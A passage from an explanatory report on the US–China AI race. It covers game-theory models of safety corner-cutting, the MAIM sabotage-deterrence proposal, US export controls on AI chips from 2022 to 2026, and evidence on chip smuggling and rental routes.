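which simplifies to s ≤ D ÷ e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = D ÷ e, or complete safety if D is larger than e.

| Lead D | Enmity e | Leader's safety s | Chance of disaster | Safety at which the rival could draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1 |

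Doubling enmity halves the leader's safety unless the lead doubles too. The threat of losing makes the leader careless, even though the rival doesn't win in any of these cases. If the teams are exactly level, neither takes any precautions.

Adding teams raises the risk of disaster because it shrinks the expected capability gap between the best two. If capabilities are drawn at random from between 0 and 0.6 and enmity is 0.8, the average chance of disaster is 75 per cent with two teams and 87.5 per cent with five.

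These bleak numbers depend on several assumptions. The team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. More safety always means less speed, although in practice an army or a bank may refuse to buy an unreliable system. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The teams choose once and can't respond if a rival slows down. And no team considers a disaster worse than losing to its bitterest enemy, which leaves out a fear that might make teams more careful.

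### Luck, information and fear

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to the model, so that the team with the lower score can still win. A quantity called decisiveness sets how much a small advantage matters. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances, so states take more care. The early history of the atomic bomb fits this pattern. Physicists in several countries published their results on fission while nobody knew whether a bomb was practical, and American scientists began to hide theirs as success came to look more likely. AI may likewise become more dangerous as it becomes more predictable, because a state that knows what it will gain from extra speed has more reason to sacrifice safety for it.

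Knowing more about a rival can raise or lower the danger. In the original model, two teams with the highest enmity (e = 1) and capabilities spread between 0 and 2 face no chance of disaster if neither knows any team's capability, a 33 per cent chance if each knows only its own, and a 42 per cent chance if each knows both. The danger rises because two teams that discover they are close in capability will both cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities is worse than secrecy only in very decisive races. In other races it helps, because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

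They also let the loser's precautions affect the result. This assumption fits AI, since both countries will run powerful models whoever is ahead. It also makes the race more dangerous, because each state takes fewer precautions when the result depends partly on the other's, and the state that is behind tends to be more careless.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race in which a catastrophe can be worse than losing. Each country either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pauses. In a simplified version, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. A country that races always beats one that pauses, and two equal countries that make the same choice each have an even chance of winning. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so racing is better only if C is below about 2.3. If the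 rival races, the country faces the risk of catastrophe either way, so racing is always better.

If C is below 2.3, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither raced. If C is above 2.3, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if it expects the other to pause too. A government's view of how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore determine whether it sees any point in negotiating. In the full model, a confident leader may also pause while the laggard races to catch up.

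In a stag hunt, each side needs to know whether the other has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that if two firms can see each other stop at once, they race only up to a definite point. If the news travels slowly enough, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing, and if trust is also low, it is the only outcome. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can pause and restart. A leader may then race some way past what safety research can handle and wait there for safety or its rival to catch up. But the longer a firm can hide its best models, the larger the secret lead it can build, and the harder restraint becomes. Knowing that a rival has stopped generally makes stopping easier, although knowing how good its models are can make a race worse.

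Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model a race between companies. Three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from an AI that automates the engineering of machine learning to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from another group's scenario and are not measurements. The laboratories move faster without the limit because each gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger it adds. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms shift resources from safety to speed as the number of competitors grows. In a large enough market, firms race even though reaching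 the goal has a negative expected value for them.

There is less evidence about real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had more than 300 participants race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Contrary to the predictions registered in advance, people took as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk made no clear difference.

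An exploratory analysis found that players took more risks after their opponent had done so and when they were behind, though the second result was statistically fragile. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both sides.

### Are the United States and China racing?

Two countries are in an AI race when each responds to what the other has done or might do by doing things it would not otherwise do. Both can build AI quickly without racing.

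Official strategies give mixed evidence of a race. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Trump administration titled its 2025 plan *Winning the Race* and described the prize as global dominance. But China's "AI Plus" policy, announced a month later, mainly sets targets for use, such as an adoption rate above 70 per cent for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a podcast from June 2026, discusses why the two countries approach AI so differently. A common account of the difference is that Americans are pursuing an AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, while Beijing wants useful AI in factories, hospitals and public services.

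Roussel and colleagues mention, however, that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all economically important work), with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used that announcement to argue that a pause by America alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

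The clearest signs that states are reacting to each other are military. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority through new technology, and predicted a shift towards "intelligentised" warfare.

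Spending is harder to compare. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2021 that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Those figures cover different years and different kinds of spending, so comparing them can't establish which side spends more today or whether either is responding to the other.

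Civilian policy also shows some reaction to advances abroad. China's 2017 plan came soon after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee called China's "Sputnik moment". When DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why both countries are speeding up investment even though they acknowledge that it could end in catastrophe. Standard investment theory predicts that such deep uncertainty would make them wait.

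Other behaviour doesn't fit a race between governments. The US government decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a strong AI chip, which a country determined to win above all else would be unlikely to do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would also probably compete hard with one another even if China had no AI industry.

Talk of a race can also help to create one. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built one, but never mentioned that neither might. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned of their mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, as Emery-Xu and colleagues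 recount. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier work warning that race rhetoric may undermine cooperation on responsible AI.

But quieter language would not stop a rival that really was building. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one, but he couldn't have known that in 1939.

The evidence for a race in military AI is good. It is weaker for a race between the American and Chinese governments to build superintelligence, because China's published targets concern adoption more than a single technical breakthrough. But American officials can't rule out a secret Chinese project, and that uncertainty may be enough to keep them racing.

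### Deterrence by sabotage

If one country seemed close to a decisive lead in AI, a rival might attack that country's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes basing deterrence on that threat, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

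*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. The threatened state could secretly corrupt the training of the rival's model or physically damage its data centres. If both sides know this, neither should try to gain such an advantage. To keep these threats from leading to war, the paper proposes that states build data centres far from cities, give each other some view of what happens inside them, and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

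AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. The threatened state therefore has to notice the project in time. Spies may find a large data centre by its power supply, but a better algorithm can leave no trace outside the building. If the state misses the decisive project, deterrence fails. It may also mistake an ordinary project for a decisive one and attack it for no reason. As in other searches for rare threats, false alarms could easily outnumber real ones.

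Deterrence also needs red lines, limits that both sides understand and can monitor. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the example of training a model that reaches some advanced level of hacking ability. A developer could cross such a line by accident, because hacking ability can come with general improvements, as it did in Mythos Preview. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* criticises the proposed red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor. It also questions whether sabotage could deny a rival its progress. Bombing a data centre, for instance, does not destroy copies of the weights kept elsewhere.

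Sabotage also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for a rival state to watch and disrupt them. A company that better protects its weights from theft, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, may also make its training runs harder to sabotage, which would weaken a system that relies on mutual vulnerability.

The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could lead to escalation. Countries have usually carried out this kind of sabotage during wars, and destroying data centres would be a dramatic step in current relations between Washington and Beijing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM only works if leaders already believe in it. A government that had never accepted the idea might treat a strike on a data centre as the start of a war. But the paper also acknowledges that a race without deterrence raises the risk of escalation too,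 so the risks of MAIM have to be compared with the risks of such a race.

Hendrycks and Khoja have good reason to say that states may threaten sabotage whether or not anyone endorses it, and even MIRI thinks MAIM frames the strategic situation correctly. That is a good reason to prepare for such threats, but it doesn't show that they would keep the peace. Keeping the peace would require better detection and clearer red lines than anyone has yet demonstrated.

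### Does a lead buy safety?

The argument for keeping a lead follows from the formula s = D ÷ e, in which a leader with more room can take more precautions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an international treaty on safety "seems fanciful", according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead instead, so it could slow down at the critical moment without losing. US export controls on chips are partly an attempt to extend that lead.

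Those ahead in a race do sometimes use their lead to be more cautious. Anthropic did so when it restricted the release of Mythos Preview, though this would have cost the company more if a rival had been about to sell an equally good model.

A lead of a few months allows only a short slowdown. In Gan's model, a laboratory that cuts the share of its compute used for research from half to a quarter finishes about four months later. If China is eight months behind, as the US Commerce Department estimated earlier in 2026, an American laboratory could accept that delay and stay ahead. If the gap is three months, which is closer to Raschka's figures for open-weight models, it would fall behind. The common limit in the same model adds more than four years, much longer than any of these estimates of the American lead.

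The lead over China also belongs to the United States as a whole, so no single company can rely on it to slow down alone. If Anthropic paused for four months, OpenAI and Google could overtake it long before a Chinese company did. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but called an enforceable agreement very hard to reach. The White House Accord that six leading AI and chip companies signed in September covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

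History gives reasons to doubt that a government would slow down either. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving because of it. The Americans discovered in 1961 that they were far ahead in missiles, but still built more than 1,000 by 1965. These cases show that a weapons programme may continue even after the fear of a rival has gone. However, leaders also wanted these weapons for other reasons, so a state leading in AI might behave differently.

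A longer lead also changes what the laggard does. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarizing related work, report that a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when the rivals are bitter enemies. So although an American lead gives American laboratories time to test their models, it could also give a hostile China more reason to skip its own tests or sabotage the American projects.

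## How controls on AI chips work

The United States tries to keep its lead in AI partly by controlling who can buy the best chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, with the narrower stated aim of keeping American technology from helping China modernise its armed forces, design weapons and monitor its population. BIS has revised the rules repeatedly since. Whether a sale needs a licence now depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who owns the buyer and who will use the chip.

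Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 2,000 of its H200 chips to a Malaysian company, which plans to rent 1,500 of them to an AI developer in China. A Taiwanese factory makes the chips, the buyer isn't Chinese, and no chip will enter China. Before November 2026, Nvidia could probably have made this sale without a licence, but it now needs one for two separate reasons.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS lists chips by their performance, so a new model falls under the rules as soon as it passes a threshold. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

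TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying speed by bit length roughly cancels that advantage. By Nvidia's specifications, an H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many, which gives the same TPP. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

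A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get round, because a designer could split one powerful chip into several weaker ones and connect them. In October 2023 BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. These are the limits for data-centre chips:

| TPP | Density at which strict limits apply | Density at which lighter limits apply |
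|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | – |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 5.92 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |
| Under 1,600 | None | None |

Under the lighter limits, an exporter can often ship after notifying BIS, without a full licence.

Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, to fall just below these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368. Its silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. The H100 has silicon of the same size but a density of about 19, so the H20 was in effect a large chip with most of its arithmetic capacity switched off.

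Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processor. The H20 moves 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H100 moves 3,350. To produce each token of text, a chip must read the model's weights from memory. If a model has 70 gigabytes of weights and serves one user, the H20 can read them all about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times. The H20 could therefore generate text slightly faster for that user, despite having less than a sixth of the H100's TPP. The H100 is still far better for training or for serving many users at once, because those tasks require many calculations for each weight read.

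Memory bandwidth is also becoming a tighter limit on chip performance. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit computing speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed an export licence after all for the H20, and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, but it relented in July.

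### Where the chip goes and who will use it

The strictest rules apply to Macau and more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to a wider group, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The November 2026 rule added Malaysia and four other countries, which is one reason Nvidia needs a licence for the sale.

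A Chinese company can buy chips through a subsidiary in another country, so since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell to any company, anywhere, if it or its parent company is headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricts sales to anyone on its list of foreign threats, the Entity List. In 2025 it extended those restrictions to affiliates of the listed companies, but BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the change for a year that November.

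A chip that otherwise needs no licence may need one because of how it will be used, for example if the exporter knows it will help to build missiles. Since November 2026, renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies has also counted as such a use. The 1,500 H200s in the Malaysian sale have a combined TPP of about 24 million, twice the new limit, so Nvidia would need a licence even if Malaysia were not on the list of countries.

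Officials judge a licence application by one of several standards. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to, while under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the exporter persuades them otherwise. Case-by-case review presumes neither. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of approval for most countries that needed a licence, and a presumption of denial for Macau, the embargoed countries and companies headquartered in any of them. The same licence requirement could therefore be mostly a check for a Saudi buyer and close to a ban for a Chinese one. The government can also open or close a market by changing the standard, without changing the list of controlled chips.

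### Goods made outside the United States

The foreign direct product rules apply American export controls to chips made abroad, including in Taiwan. They cover a foreign-made item if it meets two conditions. First, American technology, software or tools must have played a specified part in making it. Second, the product, destination, buyer and use must match a combination that BIS has listed. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American machines or design software, so almost any advanced AI chip meets the first condition.

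These rules also apply when a Chinese company designs its own AI chip and asks a foreign factory to make it. The factory may not know what the chip is for or who is behind the order. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* set out checks for chip factories and the companies that package and test chips. These companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise, for instance because an approved company designed or packaged them.

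If China could make equally good chips at home, it would have little need for American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore controls what chipmakers need as well as the chips themselves. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes China's effort to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry and presents limits on equipment as central to countering it. Making an advanced chip takes machines that print circuit patterns, lay down thin films and etch parts of them away. A factory needs every kind, so a shortage of one can hold up production. A machine also works for years, so selling one may help a rival more than selling a single batch of chips.

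The 2024 rule extended American control to some foreign-made equipment that contains chips produced with American technology, as most modern machinery does. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of this equipment and have their own controls.

The same rule covers high-bandwidth memory, because a Chinese company that can make a fast processor still has to supply it with data. When the rule came out, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States made nearly all of this memory. Memory built into a finished AI chip falls under the limits for that chip.

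### From 2022 to 2025

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it had both a score of at least 4,800, calculated in much the same way as TPP, and links to other chips with a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 BIS removed the link-speed test, which brought the A800 under the controls, and Nvidia turned to the H20.

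Companies complained that the 2022 rule was too complex and came with too little warning. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculations. It also said that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. BIS introduced the controls on memory and further equipment in December 2024.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. BIS reasoned that every export, even to a careful ally, adds some risk of theft or diversion, and it cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. But it wanted trusted foreign companies to have chips, and it expected American developers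 to need data centres abroad. The framework therefore had many exceptions, including one for 18 allies and partners, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Small orders could go to most of the world, and many other countries had national quotas. The framework also controlled some model weights.

SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, objected that the framework covered mainstream products for gaming, education and agriculture with no link to national security. It also warned that the quotas would push foreign buyers towards other suppliers. The second objection holds only if another country has enough good chips to sell, and China was short of them itself. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. The framework remained in the regulations until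 November 2026, and until then exporters could not be sure which parts of it still applied.

### January 2026: selling the H200 to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) reopened part of the Chinese market. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

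| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which rules out another special design like the H20.

To qualify for the easier review, the exporter has to meet several conditions. One is that, for each product, the total TPP shipped to China and Macau can be no more than 50 per cent of the total shipped to customers in the United States. If US customers have bought a million H200s, for example, China and Macau can receive up to 500,000 between them. The count starts from the product's launch, so the cap will hardly grow once US customers move on to newer chips.

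The exporter must also certify that its Chinese sales won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from those orders. That promise may be hard to keep because TSMC makes the H200 and the B200 with closely related processes. When demand is high, capacity used for one could have gone to the other.

Before each shipment, an independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale has to test a sample of the chips on American soil. Only exports from the United States qualify for the easier review, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to cross the Pacific twice to reach a Chinese customer. The detour also exposes it to a 25 per cent tariff that President Trump imposed on this class of chip in the same week, which gives the US government a share of the proceeds.

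Other conditions cover how the chips are used in China. The chips may not go to military or intelligence users, and the buyer must prevent such users from accessing them remotely. The exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other places. A company that rents out the chips needs BIS's approval to pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and 28 extra hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application, which seems very low given these requirements.

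BIS briefly justified the change as necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and presented the conditions as a way to keep China's computing capability from exceeding America's. It didn't explain how selling chips to China would strengthen American leadership in AI, though supporters usually point to the revenue and to China's continued reliance on American technology.

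Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change in what China can buy shrinks the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Those ratios match the TPP of Nvidia's B300, about 56,000, divided by that of the H20 and then the H200. The H200 still needs a licence, so "uncontrolled" is too strong a word for it. The second ratio also relies on the B300's speed with 4-bit numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic, the B300 is only about two and a half times as fast as the H200.

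### November 2026: renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't buy a B200 could still rent one in another country. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that until November 2026 export controls didn't stop data centres from serving customers in countries to which the chips couldn't be exported without a licence.

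BIS filed a new rule on 16 November that took effect three days later. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or an embargoed country. The requirement applies to data centres everywhere, and also to an operator that takes on such customers after its chips have arrived. Containing only a small share of American parts does not exempt foreign-made servers, although it exempts some foreign products under other export rules.

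Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200s or 333 B200s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips used to train a frontier model. But DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, which matches the H200 in arithmetic speed. The same run would take about five months on 760 H200s. The threshold therefore allows a Chinese company to train a model like those of two years ago, or to run a newer one for a modest number of users.

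The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will pass them on. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), customers with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if someone files monthly reports, and there is also an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The first exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in these countries.

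In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop companies from using rented chips to get around existing restrictions, and to treat remote access more like physical shipments. The rule is also meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models, according to its text as quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

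The January and November rules are an awkward combination. A Chinese developer can now ask for case-by-case review of H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but under the January rule its subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. An operator in Singapore could cut off a customer who broke the terms, but nobody can recall a chip once it is in Shanghai. The best argument for the combination is that renting let Chinese companies use chips such as the B200, which the January rule keeps out of China, with no cap on volume.

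### Disputes over the November rule

It is unclear whether the limit of 12 million TPP applies to each customer separately or to all customers combined. Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to computing power for companies, in the plural, while Wiley describes it as applying to an entity. A data centre that rents 500 H200s to each of two Chinese customers exceeds the limit only if their computing power is added together.

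The rule also adds up the computing power of linked data centres, which it describes as facilities that act as a unified whole by sharing resources, balancing work and copying data between them. Otherwise, an operator could spread a large Chinese contract over several buildings and keep each one under the limit. But most large cloud companies connect their data centres roughly this way, so an operator with sites in ten countries might have to treat them all as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power they provide to Chinese-owned customers separate. That would make compliance easier to prove, though it might leave expensive chips idle when demand shifts. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators. Slow links between the operators' data centres would make it hard to train one large model, but would matter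 much less for running copies of a finished one.

The most contentious provisions concern chips that were already in place. Data centres that provided more than the limit to Chinese-owned customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of such earlier arrangements contestable. Operators can answer that they relied on BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014. Treating those arrangements as past violations could expose companies to penalties for contracts they had good reason to think lawful, while letting them all continue would preserve the advantage of developers who rented early over those who waited.

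BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so BIS's staff may have to settle these questions without having chosen the wording. Stan reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this happen before. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before existing data centres must have their licences.

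## How chips get past the controls, and what the controls have changed

Export controls apply when a company sells or ships a chip, but the chip then works for years and can change hands several times. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after the sale and notice when someone diverts it through a third country, but give them no way to do either. Chinese companies have ended up using large numbers of restricted chips. Analysts disagree about how many, and about whether the controls have still held China back.

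### The routes

Smugglers usually begin with an order that looks lawful. For example, a company in Malaysia orders servers, signs papers that name it as the end user, and ships the servers on to China when they arrive. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds the same mix of shell companies and false paperwork in four American federal cases.

The original seller may never see that last step. Nvidia sells partly through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro and through a few big distributors, which supply a much larger number of small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips. They can't deliberately avoid finding out, though, and warning signs oblige them to ask questions.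 There have been plenty of warning signs. In most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than its business seemed to need and got them anyway, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

The trade in restricted chips is fairly open inside China. Reporters for GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) met middlemen who match buyers with suppliers, and repairers who salvage parts from dead boards.

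Many companies did not need to smuggle chips because they could rent them. Before the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian-owned data centre could generally buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to Alibaba. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can also build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Since December 2025, some Chinese buyers have also been able to buy one strong chip, the H200, under licence.

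### How many chips

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips "probably make up almost half" of China's AI compute. Washington can still cut off some of these chips, but not all of them.

The other prominent estimate covers only chips that reached China. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimates that they amount to restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. The figure first appeared in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), and Nanos and colleagues explained some of the evidence three weeks later. The firm compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China, and the first number is much larger year after year. But the method may count chips as smuggled when they are in warehouses or unreported data centres, and outsiders can't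 check the firm's private data.

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* equates 1.5 gigawatts with as many as 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt per chip. That is probably too many chips if the 1.5 gigawatts includes power for the rest of the server. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, and a rack with 72 newer Blackwell chips draws well over 130. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 800,000 to 1.2 million chips.

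Anyone can check part of the case in public trade statistics. When a server made in Taiwan travels to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import from Taiwan. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. Much of the difference could be ordinary servers, which need no licence and fall under the same customs code, so they also looked at prices. Servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, about the price of a machine with eight AI chips, and the price rose sharply in 2026.

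They put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would buy 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips, which would draw 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. The trade recorded in one year of public statistics therefore accounts for perhaps a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts, and less if some of the servers contained licensed H200s, which TSMC also makes in Taiwan. The rest of the estimate depends on the private data, including the firm's belief that the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

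Documents from inside China confirm that restricted chips are there, but they don't show how many. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes a Shanghai company that offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The filing gave a serial number, and a bank has good reason to check that its collateral exists. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle, since a rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Other filings, which Moonshot disputes, suggest that the company rents banned servers in China from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller.

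Universities on the US blacklist have bought Nvidia chips, according to procurement records reported in Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026). Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces can't show whether a chip was smuggled or rented.

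### Megaspeed and the prosecutions

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with close ties to China, is suspected of using both routes. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It also rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

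US officials suspect that some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it hasn't said how many it found there. As Grunewald recounts, the Justice Department has taken over the investigation, but no court has found that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

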